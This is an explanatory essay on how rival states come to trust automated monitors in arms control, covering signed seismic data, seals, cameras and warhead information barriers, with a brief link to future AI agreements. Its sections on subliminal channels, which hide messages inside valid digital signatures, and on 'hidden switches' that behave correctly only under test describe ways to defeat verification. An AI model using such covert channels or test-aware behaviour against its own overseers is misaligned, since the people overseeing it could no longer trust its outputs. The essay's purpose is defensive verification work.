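# Trusting automated monitors to verify compliance between rival parties

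## What an automated monitor must do for two sides that distrust each other

An automated monitor is an unattended instrument or program that gathers evidence about whether a party is keeping a promise. States have relied on such devices in arms control for decades. Seismometers record underground nuclear explosions, cameras photograph stores of nuclear material between inspectors' visits, and satellite sensors detect the flash of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. The host is the party whose territory, weapon or data centre is being checked, and the monitoring party is the one that wants to know whether the host is complying.

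This history raises the question of what conditions led rival states to accept an instrument's readings on a matter as grave as nuclear weapons, and whether the same conditions could hold for agreements about AI. In those agreements, the activity to check is computation inside a data centre, and the monitor might itself be an AI model.

### A sealed station on a rival's land

Suppose two rival states agree to stop testing nuclear weapons underground. Each already has its own satellites, seismic stations and other sensors, known as national technical means, which work without the other's help. The American Vela satellites detected numerous atmospheric explosions by countries that had not signed the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, according to *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989), a survey of monitoring equipment by Sandia National Laboratories, the US weapons laboratory that built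 much of it.

Small underground tests are harder to detect from abroad, especially if the tester muffles the explosion by setting it off in a cavity. To verify a total ban, or a low limit on the size of tests, Sandia's engineers wanted seismic stations 100 to 1,000 kilometres apart. In a country as large as the Soviet Union, that spacing requires stations inside its borders.

The idea of leaving sealed instruments on a rival's soil goes back to the "black box" proposal of 1962-63, and Sandia built a working version, the National Seismic Station, during the test-ban talks of the late 1970s. The station ran unattended, and two 2,000-litre propane tanks could power its 150-watt system for about a year. Its seismometers sat at the bottom of a borehole, next to a circuit that attached a check code to every one-second block of data, computed from the data and a secret key. If anyone tried to raise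 the package from the hole, the circuit destroyed its keys.

The host can reach the station at any hour and may have something to hide, so the monitoring party fears interference. The host could replace the real signal with a recording of a quiet day, or cut the power on the day of a test and blame the weather. Forged data and missing data are separate problems, since even an untampered seismometer records nothing while it is off. Jay Brotz of Sandia makes a similar distinction in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, treating the correctness of a measurement as a property of the equipment and its completeness as a property of the whole system.

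The host also fears that foreign equipment in its soil might collect more than ground motion. Even while keeping its promise, it could be accused of cheating because of an error or evidence made up by the monitoring party. Sandia addressed the fear of spying by leaving the data unencrypted, so the host could read everything as it left the station and confirm that it contained only seismic readings. The check codes still exposed any alteration.

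In a treaty between two powers, each side usually both monitors and is monitored, as Brotz notes, so each must accept whatever intrusion it demands of the other. But the burden may not feel equal. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, observed that the United States was more open than the Soviet Union and so easier for outsiders to monitor. Washington therefore tended to ask for stricter procedures than Moscow thought necessary, which could make the Americans appear to be obstructing the talks.

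Engineers use "authentication" for assuring the monitoring party that a device and its data are genuine, and "certification" for assuring the host that the device is safe and reveals nothing beyond what the parties agreed. Brotz reduces both to one test, which is whether the equipment does everything on the agreed list of functions and nothing else. The two sides bring opposite worries to that test, so a feature that reassures one can alarm the other. Encryption, for example, protects the data against forgery but also prevents the host from seeing what is leaving its territory.

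### From the sensor to the decision

Before a reading can have a political effect, it passes through five stages, each of which can fail in its own way: the sensor, the data channel, the processing, the result and the human decision.

The simplest attack on a sensor is to open its vault and move, shield or swap the instrument. No lock will stop a state on its own territory, so designers make the equipment tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves a trace. The worldwide network built for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 keeps its equipment in locked vaults, cabinets or buildings with intrusion switches. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how analysts also look for sudden changes in a station's background noise and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network. If a host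 doctored one station's data, it would have to explain why neighbouring stations recorded something different.

The data channel, which carries the readings out of the country, is vulnerable to forgery. A Greek team showed that it could interrupt and even falsify data from networked seismic sensors, as reported in Route Fifty's *Sensors That Track Earthquakes Are Hackable, Researchers Find* (2021). The test-ban organisation sends its data through encrypted connections, which makes alteration far harder, but other seismic monitors often lack that protection. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who worked on this problem at Sandia for years, requires in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* proof of who sent a message and proof that nobody has altered, repeated or delayed it. Repetition matters because a forger could hide a test by resending genuine data from a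 quiet day.

Two cryptographic tools provide most of the protection against this. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, computed by a public method, that changes if the file changes at all. A digital signature is a code attached to data that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can make. The station hashes a block of readings and uses its secret key to turn the hash into a signature. The receiver hashes the readings that arrived and uses a matching public key to check the result against the signature. If any reading has been altered, the hash will be different and the check will fail. If the signed block includes the time, the receiver can easily spot an old block.

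The public key matters because the host fears being falsely accused. If the sender and receiver share a single secret key, anyone who can check an authentication code can also make one, so the monitoring party could fabricate evidence. The problem grows when many states must check the same data. A 1996 Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key methods for multilateral monitoring.

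A monitor's signatures are only as secure as the cryptography behind them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, so it is unclear whether any signature scheme is affected, but they said that the newer US standards meant to withstand quantum computers are unaffected. If a station must stand untouched for years, somebody has to be able to replace its cryptography without reopening the question of who controls the station.

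The third stage, processing, turns raw data into something an analyst can use, and the software that does it may be rigged. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, warns of the "hidden switch", a feature that lets an adversary make the equipment behave correctly in tests and give altered results in real use, so testing will not find it. If inspectors already trust one copy of a program, they can compare its hash with that of the installed copy to detect even a single changed bit. But a matching hash does not establish that the first copy was trustworthy. For that, someone must compare what the software does with what the parties agreed it should do, and Brotz concedes that such comparisons leave room for doubt and that many of the tools for making them do not yet exist. Processing data in one place also carries a simpler risk. *Initial CTBT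 international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, another Sandia paper of 1996, flagged the test-ban network's data centre as a potential single point of failure.

Even a monitor that nobody has tampered with can produce a wrong result. Seismologists distinguish detection, which means noticing and locating an event, from identification, which means determining what kind of event it was. The American satellites handle these as two steps. A flash above a set brightness triggers the optical sensor. The onboard processor then checks how fast the light rose, how long it lasted and whether several detectors registered it together, to distinguish a nuclear burst from lightning.

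A false alarm is a report of a violation that did not happen, and a missed violation is a real one that the monitor fails to report. Making an instrument more sensitive usually reduces missed violations but increases false alarms. How much anyone should trust a given alarm also depends on the base rate, which is how common real violations are among the events examined.

The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, puts numbers on both errors. It generally sets the probability of a false alarm in its statistical tests of nuclear accounts at a small value such as 1 per cent, and it does so before running them. For missed violations it works backwards from the risk it will accept. If a store holds N similar items, and a thief would have to tamper with at least D of them to get enough material for concern,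 then the number of items that inspectors should measure is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up,

where β is the accepted chance of missing the theft. Take 100 containers, of which a thief would have to tamper with five. A 90 per cent chance of catching the theft (β = 0.1) means measuring 37 containers. A 50 per cent chance takes 13, and a 20 per cent chance only five. The IAEA uses all three levels. The formula assumes that each measurement is nearly perfect, so the real chances can be lower.

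The last stage is a human decision. *Putting the CTBT into practice* explains that under the test-ban treaty the network supplies data and the member states judge compliance. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the problem to a treaty that keeps two parties on opposite banks of a frozen river. Whether anyone tries to cross depends on how thin the ice is, which represents monitoring, how deep the water is, which represents the consequences of getting caught, and what is worth having on the far bank. Those consequences include humiliation and the loss of this treaty and perhaps of others. Two officials can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the monitoring is good enough, because they disagree about what the rival wants.

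Bad faith can also come from within one of the two sides. In their history of the nuclear testing talks of the 1980s, van der Vink and Paine accuse American opponents of a test ban of misrepresenting the uncertainties of seismic monitoring so that testing could continue.

### Why states want machines, and where the trust goes

States use instruments despite all these ways they can fail, partly because inspectors go home and the host knows when they are gone. The IAEA uses cameras and seals to maintain what it calls continuity of knowledge while its inspectors are away. By 1989 it had more than 200 twin-camera film units in service, each built to run unattended for three months and take a picture every 20 minutes. A job that takes 15 minutes could still fall between two frames. The video system that Sandia designed as a replacement could shorten the gap to one minute.

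Hosts also have a reason to prefer machines to foreign inspectors, who can see and remember things unrelated to the inspection and may be spies. An instrument can be limited to one kind of measurement, and the host can check that limit beforehand. For the most secret objects, such as warheads, designers also add an information barrier, which processes the measurement internally and releases only the information both sides have agreed to share.

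A machine also lets both sides agree on a rule in advance and apply it equally to each other. The Office of Technology Assessment says such talks usually start from the assumption that the other side would cheat if it were confident of escaping notice. Parties who assume this will see any judgement made after the event as partisan. A threshold chosen before anyone knows whom it will embarrass is easier to accept, though people still have to choose it and decide what to do when a reading crosses it.

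None of this removes the need for trust. Brotz argues that whether a state believes its rival's declarations matters less than whether it believes the measurements used to check them. To believe a measurement, a state must trust the people who built, installed and read the device. Formal ownership does little to establish that trust, since an hour alone with the device may be enough for someone to tamper with it. Brotz counts equipment as host-provided if the host was the last party to have sole control of it, even if it is an ordinary commercial product.

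In 1988, Simmons made the most ambitious claim that engineers can solve this problem, calling his scheme a complete technical solution. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* presumes that the two parties distrust each other and are deceitful. Its scheme combines separate authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed, and nobody can pass off a forgery unless all the parties collude.

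The paper's proof is complete for the data channel. It assumes that a working measuring system already exists and that a party can cheat only by manipulating the data. The proof does not cover the sensor or its software, which engineers are still working on. *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects*, a list of work at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, includes a January 2026 paper on how to detect tampering with a radiation detector.

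## Proving that the sensor data are real

### The black boxes of 1962-63

The earliest plans for guarding a seismic station on a rival's land relied on a sealed vault and a courier. In September 1962, scientists from both blocs met in London at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of unofficial meetings on disarmament. They suggested that unmanned stations might ease the dispute over inspections inside the Soviet Union. Moscow then offered three of these "black boxes" in the earthquake zones of Soviet Asia. The United States reportedly wanted at least seven to ten, several of them in western Russia, according to *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963), from the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists. The boxes would have been large underground vaults, sealed except when staff of an international commission visited.

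The American design appears in a paper attached to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, a State Department record of a 1963 meeting between William Foster, head of the US arms control agency, and two Soviet diplomats. Each station would have two sets of seismometers, one for rapid vibrations and one for slow ones, each measuring motion in three directions. It would also have a clock, a means of calibration and a recorder that could hold two or three months of data. Courier-inspectors would collect the recordings every couple of months, so the stations were to be at sites with good transport.

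The paper sketched ten stations for the United States, most of them next to seismic stations that Americans already ran. The new stations would mainly validate the data from those seismic stations. If a host doctored its own record of an event, it would also have to doctor the record in the nearby sealed vault to match.

The Americans worried that a country could doctor seismic data to pass off a nuclear test as an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, so the first wave to reach a distant seismometer should always move the ground up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the first movement is down. When experts from East and West met in Geneva in 1958, this was the only method they accepted for telling the two apart. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, recount the Western objection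 that at most stations anyone could reverse the recorded direction by switching a few wires. A country that did this would not need to hide the test's signal.

This mattered a good deal because earthquakes were so common. Witnesses told Congress in March 1963 that the Soviet Union had about 170 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4. Stations outside the country could definitely identify 20 of them and find some evidence of an earthquake in another 75, which left 75 unexplained. FAS reported estimates that the black boxes would improve identification by 15 to 60 per cent. The boxes would also help to locate events. According to the American paper, inspectors would probably have to search 700 to 800 square kilometres for signs of a test if there were few stations nearby.

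Foster told the Soviet diplomats that three stations were not enough. Semyon Tsarapkin replied that three in each country would be enough to supplement the stations each side already ran, and proposed American sites in South Carolina, New Mexico and Washington State. The two sides were further apart on inspections. Moscow would accept only two or three visits a year. They were still arguing about numbers when the talks stalled, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

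The design had a weakness that more stations would not have fixed. A vault and a courier protect a tape only as long as the vault stays shut and the courier is honest. If someone reached the recorder, they could replace the tape with a well-made fake that looked the same as a real one.

### A code that the host can read but cannot forge

Sandia protected both the data and the hole they came from. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* describes the physical protection. Engineers fit the seismometers into a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. The assembly is so solid that drilling or hammering at it will probably disturb the seismometers, which record the disturbance. The parties also conduct random inspections.

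The cryptography has to satisfy both a host that wants to read every message and a monitoring party that wants to be sure the host wrote none of them. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) starts from the observation that a receiver can recognise a genuine message only if it contains something the receiver already expects. Suppose a reading is 48 bits long, and the station adds 16 zeros to the end and encrypts all 64 bits together. The receiver decrypts the message and checks for the zeros. A good cipher mixes the bits so thoroughly that a change anywhere will scramble the whole message, including the zeros. A forger who does not know the key can only guess, and one guess in 65,536 (2^16) will decrypt to something that ends in 16 zeros.

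Encryption ties the reading to the zeros, but the host still needs to see the reading. An ordinary cipher uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so a host that held the key in advance could forge messages. The monitoring party must therefore hand over each key only after the message has been sent. Until then, the host must trust that the message contains only ground motion data, which is hard to accept if the message is long.

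A two-key cipher removes the wait. One key encrypts and the other decrypts, and nobody can work out the encryption key from the decryption key. The host gets the decryption key beforehand and reads each message before passing it on, but it cannot produce a new message.

The station that Sandia National Laboratories built in the late 1970s instead left its data readable and added check codes. Sandia wrote in 1989 that the station replaced its secret key automatically at intervals, from a stock of keys that would last several years. A radiation shield prevented anyone from probing the circuit for the keys.

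### A message hidden in the code

This arrangement lets the host read the data, but the authentication code looks like a random string of bits, so a suspicious host will want to know whether it also carries other information.

Simmons found that signed sensor messages could carry hidden information. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery to a 1978 American plan for counting missiles. The United States would move its Minuteman missiles secretly among 1,000 silos, and the Soviet Union would verify their number without learning which silos were full. In Anderson's account, there were to be 100 missiles, and a Soviet sensor in each silo would sign a single bit, meaning "missile" or "no missile", which an American station would forward to Moscow. The missiles' locations would stay secret only if the messages carried no other information. Ten extra bits would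 be enough to identify a silo, since 2^10 is 1,024, and Moscow could then have targeted only the full ones.

Here the monitoring party owned the device and the host feared what it might send, as the Soviet Union would have with an American seismometer. The National Security Agency, which had helped develop the protocol, accepted that the attack could work in theory but thought it easy to prevent. The United States dropped the plan, and Simmons gives cost as the reason. Some details may be wrong. In *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (ScienceBlogs, 2018), Klaus Schmeh reports a reader's suspicion that Simmons confused the Minuteman with another missile, the MX, though this would not affect the cryptography.

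The simplest version of the trick hides one bit. The device's designer builds it with two encryption keys, but the host believes there is only one. The two keys turn the same reading into different coded messages, but both messages decrypt to that reading under the key the host holds. The device uses the first key to send a hidden 0 and the second to send a hidden 1. The host decrypts the message, finds the reading it expected and lets the message through. The receiver knows both keys, so it can tell which one the device used.

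The hidden bit makes forgery easier, because twice as many coded messages now count as genuine. In the example with 16 zeros, a forger's chance of success doubles to one in 32,768. Simmons called the channel subliminal because it is in plain view, yet under reasonable conditions detecting it can be as hard as breaking the cipher.

Digital signatures made the problem worse. Many of them contain a random number that the signer chooses afresh each time, and this can carry a long message at no cost to security. In the ElGamal scheme, one of two that Simmons analysed, everyone knows a large prime number p and a base w. The signer picks a secret number u and publishes k, which is the remainder when w^u is divided by p. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r, computes x as the remainder of w^r, and finds the number y that satisfies

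m = ux + ry (mod p − 1).

Here "mod" means that only the remainder after division counts. The signature consists of x and y. Anyone can check it by confirming that k^x × x^y and w^m leave the same remainder when divided by p.

Nobody checks that r is random, so the signer can put a hidden message in its place. A partner who knows u can recover it by solving the equation for r:

r = (m − ux) / y (mod p − 1).

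For example, let p = 23, w = 5 and u = 7, so k = 17. To hide the number 3 behind the message 13, the signer sets r to 3 and gets x = 10 and y = 3. The host computes 17^10 × 10^3 and 5^13, finds that both leave a remainder of 21 when divided by 23, and accepts the signature, which is genuine. The partner computes 13 − 7 × 10 = −57, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 22. Dividing 9 by y, which is 3, gives the hidden number, 3. With numbers of realistic size, the hidden message can be as long as the visible one.

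The partner needs the secret signing key u to read the hidden message, so this trick fails if the station keeps its key from everyone. Anderson describes a cruder trick that would still work, in which a rigged device tries random numbers until the signature bits at positions agreed beforehand match the message. Hiding ten bits would take about a thousand tries. Anderson's remedy is a signature with no random number in it, such as basic RSA, a widely used public-key method. Each message then has only one valid signature under a given key, so the device cannot hide information by choosing among signatures.

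### Evidence that outsiders will accept

Public-key signatures also let an accuser show third countries that its data are real, provided that the signing key is in the station and nowhere else. In Sandia's first design, the accuser held the same secret key as the station, so a third country could not rule out that the accuser had forged the data.

The proviso matters because Sandia's designers foresaw an excuse. A state caught by signed data could claim that the official in charge of the key had defected and that the incriminating message was forged, and nobody could easily disprove it. In Anderson's account, the designers solved this by having the seismic package generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it, so that no official ever had the key. They chose RSA partly because the station sent about 100 million bits a day, and the older alternative, one-time authentication codes, uses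 up new secret key with every message.

In *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications*, Omura outlines how such a station might fit into a treaty. A tamper-proof module would sign each block of seismic data and send it to Washington and Moscow, and perhaps to a United Nations site. The Soviet Union might have similar instruments in the United States.

The final version of Simmons's scheme also deals with false claims of a lost key. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* uses separate authentication channels, so if a state gives away its key, or pretends to have, the other channels still authenticate the readings. An outside arbiter can follow the reasoning without trusting either side.

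Signing can also let the host inspect the data before release. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) describe the "Red Box", a warhead-monitoring device that checks that data came from authentic instruments, then signs them and passes them to the host. The host reviews the data and forwards them to the monitoring party. The host can withhold the data but cannot alter them without invalidating the signature.

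### Signing the data of the test-ban network

*Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended in 1996 that every critical station in the test-ban network authenticate its data with public-key signatures. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* also called for authenticating the commands that operators send to stations. A forged command might change a sensor's settings so that it recorded explosions as smaller than they were, and the false readings would still carry a valid signature. The paper also recommended that several parties share control of the keys, so that no single party could abuse them.

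Sandia then showed that the method worked on real equipment. Herrington's *Data surety demonstrations* reports successful trials on a new system and a refitted older one. A 1999 trial, described in *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations*, extended signing to stations that sample the air for radioactive particles. Operators sent a command that made the station create a new pair of keys and return the public one. They could therefore replace a key without visiting the station, and the private key never had to leave it.

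Putting the system into service was harder than demonstrating it. Herrington, Rembold and colleagues admit in *Certification of U.S. International Monitoring System Stations* that correct authentication "has been problematic", partly because station operators and manufacturers did not have detailed specifications. Suitable equipment later came on the market, and Sandia began rehearsing each American station's inspection before the treaty organisation's team arrived. During a rehearsal, engineers cut the power, interrupt the satellite timing signal, change keys remotely and check that the station rejoins the network properly. Some stations must also run for at least three months to qualify. An array at Mina, Nevada, was among the first American stations to pass.

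Some work for the treaty still compares signatures with shared-key codes. A conference poster by Mukhortova, for example, considers both for sending data during on-site inspections. The shared-key method hashes each message together with a secret key, which exposes tampering by an outsider. But because both ends hold the same key, only a signature can stop a sender from later denying that it sent the data.

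A station meant to last for decades may still be in use when someone breaks its signature scheme. The mathematician John Pollard broke one of the two schemes in Simmons's 1985 paper within a week of Simmons's talk. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 could let a forger fabricate both old and new readings from any sensor that uses an affected scheme. New keys would not help if they used the same broken scheme. Operators would need to install a new scheme, through a command that the station could still authenticate, and sign their archives again before anyone learned to forge them.

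### Seals and cameras

Unlike a seismometer, a steel drum of plutonium doesn't produce data that a circuit can sign, so the IAEA relies on seals to show whether anyone has opened a container and on cameras to show what happened around it.

A seal can be weak as long as nobody can remove it and put it back, or replace it with a copy. In the early 1980s Sandia began to develop a seal for spent fuel assemblies, the bundles of used fuel rods that reactors store under water. An inspector lowers a reading head that sends an ultrasonic pulse into the seal and records the echo, which is different for every seal. Removing the seal destroys the pattern that produces its echo. Another device from the American weapons laboratories uses an optical fibre looped around the warheads in an armoury. Moving a warhead changes the fibre's length, and the light passing through the fibre reveals a change of less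 than a thousandth of a millimetre.

Signatures can also protect against copies. Omura describes a method developed for share certificates, in which a narrow beam of light measures the random pattern of fibres along a line in the paper. The issuer signs this measurement with a secret key and prints the result on the certificate as a bar code. Anyone can then measure the paper again and check the measurement against the bar code. A forger can copy the bar code but not the fibres. The same approach works for any object with a random pattern that nobody can duplicate or remove.

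Cameras have to be authenticated as well, because a cheat could unplug one and feed the recorder a film of an empty room. The video system that Sandia National Laboratories developed for the IAEA in the 1980s authenticated the signal between the camera and the recorder. In tests that simulated two and a half years of use, ten units ran without losing any surveillance. The system could hold only 26,000 pictures, enough for 18 days at its fastest rate of one a minute. To cover the usual three months between visits, it could take a picture about every five minutes, which was still about four times as often as the older film cameras.

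### When the host withholds the data

These measures can show that the data received are genuine, but they cannot make the host send any. The host usually controls the station's power supply, the road to it, and the cable or satellite link that transmits its readings.

The test-ban network reduces the problem by having stations store their data when communications break. According to Herrington and colleagues, inspectors check that a station can send the missing data once the link is restored. Late readings should therefore fill the gap left by an accidental break, with signatures as good as any others. If a gap stays open, either the station was not recording or somebody has withheld the data, and the signatures cannot show which happened or why.

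On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Seismic and infrasound stations in the test-ban treaty's monitoring network registered the blast. Two days later the Russian stations at Dubna and Kirov, which sample the air for radioactive particles, stopped sending data, and two more stations stopped on 13 August. The treaty organisation said that the operators had reported communication and network problems. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending the data was voluntary, which Russia could argue because the treaty has never entered into force. Some of the stations later resumed transmission and began sending their stored data.

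A technical fault is possible, but four failures within days of a nuclear accident made many observers suspicious. The failures were conspicuous and did little to hide that something had gone wrong, but they could still delay or block outsiders' efforts to identify the radioactive substances that had escaped and so work out what Russia had been testing.

Iran's dispute with the IAEA lasted longer and did more damage. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the additional monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. The agency's cameras kept running under a temporary arrangement, but Iran held the recordings and promised to hand them over only if the United States lifted its sanctions. In June 2022, after the agency's board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, Iran removed 27 cameras. The IAEA had still not seen the recordings when it reported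 that it had lost its continuity of knowledge about Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

Until June 2022, the evidence in that dispute existed, and if Iran had released it, the agency could have checked it for tampering and filled in most of the missing history. Once the cameras were gone, there was nothing to release, and inspectors would have had to reconstruct events from Iranian records and whatever equipment they could find and count. For a treaty, the length of a gap therefore matters as much as its cause. The parties can agree in advance how long a station may go without transmitting before inspectors have the right to visit, so that no one has to prove the host cut the cable on purpose.

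## Showing a result without revealing the secret

A host can let seismic data leave its territory because ground motion isn't secret. Treaties that limit nuclear warheads are harder to verify, because the most direct evidence that a sealed container holds a warhead is the radiation it emits, and a full record of that radiation also contains information about the warhead's design. Engineers developed the information barrier so that the monitoring party could rely on this evidence without seeing it.

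### What radiation and X-rays give away

Every nuclear warhead contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both emit gamma rays. Elements come in varieties called isotopes, which differ in their number of neutrons. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies. A detector that sorts the rays by energy produces a graph called a spectrum, in which each isotope appears as a set of peaks.

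An expert can learn much more from a spectrum than which isotopes are present. Bukharin, in *Russian and US technology development in support of nuclear warhead and material*, lists some of what it can reveal. The relative heights of the peaks give the proportions of the isotopes. Their absolute heights, together with the detector's position, give a minimum mass. Decay products show how long ago the plutonium was purified. Some rays scatter on their way out, lose energy and register between the peaks, which helps an analyst estimate how thick the surrounding materials are.

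On 5 July 1989, the Soviet navy let American scientists place a germanium detector on a missile tube of the cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta in the Black Sea. An American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had arranged the visit with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to test whether radiation detectors could verify limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea. In *The Black Sea Experiment*, Cochran (2011) recalls that a KGB officer stood over the team to enforce a ten-minute limit. By adding set-up and calibration periods, the team collected about 24 minutes of data from directly above the warhead.

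In *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (1990), Fetter, Cochran and colleagues found peaks from uranium-235 and plutonium-239 in the warhead's gamma-ray spectrum, which was strong evidence that it was nuclear. They also found signs of uranium-232, an isotope that forms in reactors, and inferred that the Soviet Union had made the warhead's uranium from used reactor fuel. They then tried to reconstruct the warhead by adjusting the thickness of each layer in a model until it matched the spectrum. Many combinations of thicknesses fitted, with anything from 3 to 6 kilograms of plutonium. They concluded that short measurements from a few positions could not reveal sensitive design details.

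Russian weapons laboratories disputed this. According to Cochran, scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American warheads, had meanwhile searched a library of American designs for the one that best fitted the spectrum. Cochran was told that they had identified the general type of weapon, and he thought this harmless to Soviet security. The account of their finding is second-hand, but the method makes sense. A spectrum may contain too little information to work out a design from scratch but enough to pick one from a list. How much a reading reveals therefore depends on what the other side already knows, which the host cannot be sure of.

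An X-ray image can reveal even more. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. To check that no banned missiles left a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, American inspectors lived at its gate. The plant had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. The Americans installed a large X-ray machine called CargoScan to scan missiles in their railway wagons.

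On 1 March 1990 a wagon carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Americans asked to scan it. The Soviet side had not yet accepted that the scanner was ready, and had raised concerns about storing images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The wagon stayed in a building in the American compound until 9 March, when the plant removed it without a scan. Soviet officials did agree to open the missile's canister for the inspectors to look inside. Two more missiles left the same day without being scanned, and the US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister.

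Lifflander (2015) describes the affair as a disagreement about whether the scanner was ready, so it was not only a quarrel over secrets. The concern about tape did involve secrecy, because analysts can study a stored image for years. Experts from both countries spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedures, and the scanner was working by the end of the month.

### Inside an information barrier

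After the Black Sea measurements, Fetter and colleagues suggested that future detectors could protect secrets by recording only a few narrow bands of energy. Weapons laboratories went further and sealed the whole analysis inside an information barrier.

The Trilateral Initiative produced one of the most detailed designs. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked out how the agency could inspect plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning its secret characteristics. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the equipment. The container goes into a shielded chamber with a germanium detector for gamma rays and a second detector for neutrons. Shielded cables carry the signals to a closed cabinet, where simple computers analyse them and compare the results with agreed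 thresholds. The outcomes leave through a data barrier, which lets a few bits of information travel in one direction only. An early prototype showed each outcome as a red or green light.

The computers have no hard drives. Their programs are stored on chips that nobody can rewrite, and the measurements are kept in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. An operator can only press a few switches. If anyone opens the cabinet during a secret measurement, a separate circuit called the security watchdog cuts the power, which erases the data.

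The system also has an open mode, in which inspectors can measure non-secret plutonium and examine the raw data. The watchdog has no data link to the measuring computers, so they receive no signal indicating which mode the system is in. This makes it harder to build the "hidden switch" that Tolk warned of, which would make the equipment work properly only during tests. Such a switch is still possible, because a rigged program might identify a warhead from its spectrum.

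Inspectors could also learn secrets without seeing the data inside the box. Tolk points out that a short counting time would indicate a strong source. In the American prototypes, a mechanical iris in front of the germanium detector kept the count rate constant for any object, which should remove much of this clue. MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues (1998) add in *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information* that inspectors must not bring their own detectors, including the film badges that record a wearer's radiation dose.

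### Testing for attributes

The computer inside the barrier can apply an attribute test, which checks whether an object has properties that any warhead or warhead component should have. In *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives*, Johnson (2000) requires an attribute to be relevant, measurable, limited in what it might reveal and open to negotiation. If a property's existence is secret, the two sides cannot discuss testing for it. Practical limits also narrow the choice of attributes. American scientists wanted to test for gallium, which weapon makers add to plutonium metal, but their detectors could not find clear signs of it in samples known to contain it.

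In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated a barrier with six attribute tests to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. They used a real pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon.

| Attribute | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium is present | Peaks at least five standard deviations above background | Gamma rays at energies typical of plutonium |
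| Isotopes fit weapons use | Less than 0.1 gram of plutonium-240 per gram of plutonium-239 | Relative heights of gamma peaks |
| Mass is large enough | More than 500 grams | Neutron count combined with the isotope ratio |
| Plutonium is not an oxide | Signs of oxide missing from the gamma rays, the neutrons or both | A gamma peak linked to oxygen, and surplus neutrons |
| Plutonium is old | Purified before 1 January 1997 | Build-up of americium-241, a decay product |
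| Object is symmetrical | Each of eight banks of detectors within 15 per cent of their average | Neutron counts around the object |

To see how the isotope and mass tests work, suppose an object contains 6 grams of plutonium-240 for every 100 grams of plutonium-239. The gamma-ray computer calculates a ratio of 0.06, which is below 0.1, so the object passes the isotope test. Most neutrons from spontaneous fission come from plutonium-240, and the system uses their number to calculate that the object contains 60 grams of it. Dividing 60 by 0.06 gives 1,000 grams of plutonium-239, for a total of 1,060 grams, and the object also passes the mass test.

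If the same neutrons came from plutonium typical of power reactors, with a ratio of about 0.25, there would be only 240 grams of plutonium-239. The total would be 300 grams, and the object would fail both tests. In each case the monitoring party sees only two lights.

Johnson explains that secrecy shaped the isotope threshold. The United States had published the composition of its weapons-grade plutonium, but Russia kept its figure secret, so the designers chose a round number that did not indicate either country's figure. It was far enough from the values for both weapons-grade and reactor-grade plutonium that a measurement error of 10 per cent would rarely matter. The mass threshold came from the fact, already declassified by Washington, that every American pit containing plutonium has at least 500 grams of it.

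The staff first measured two non-secret samples in open mode, with the data visible, and then measured the pit in secure mode. The Russian visitors then chose one of the samples to be measured again in secure mode, to show that the lights matched the earlier results. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* records that the system confirmed the pit's declared characteristics on 16 August without releasing secret information. White (2012), in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*, adds that it confirmed all six attributes in about an hour. The American laboratory had certified the equipment for use on a real weapon component, but the Russians had not authenticated it, so they were still relying on American equipment to report the results accurately.

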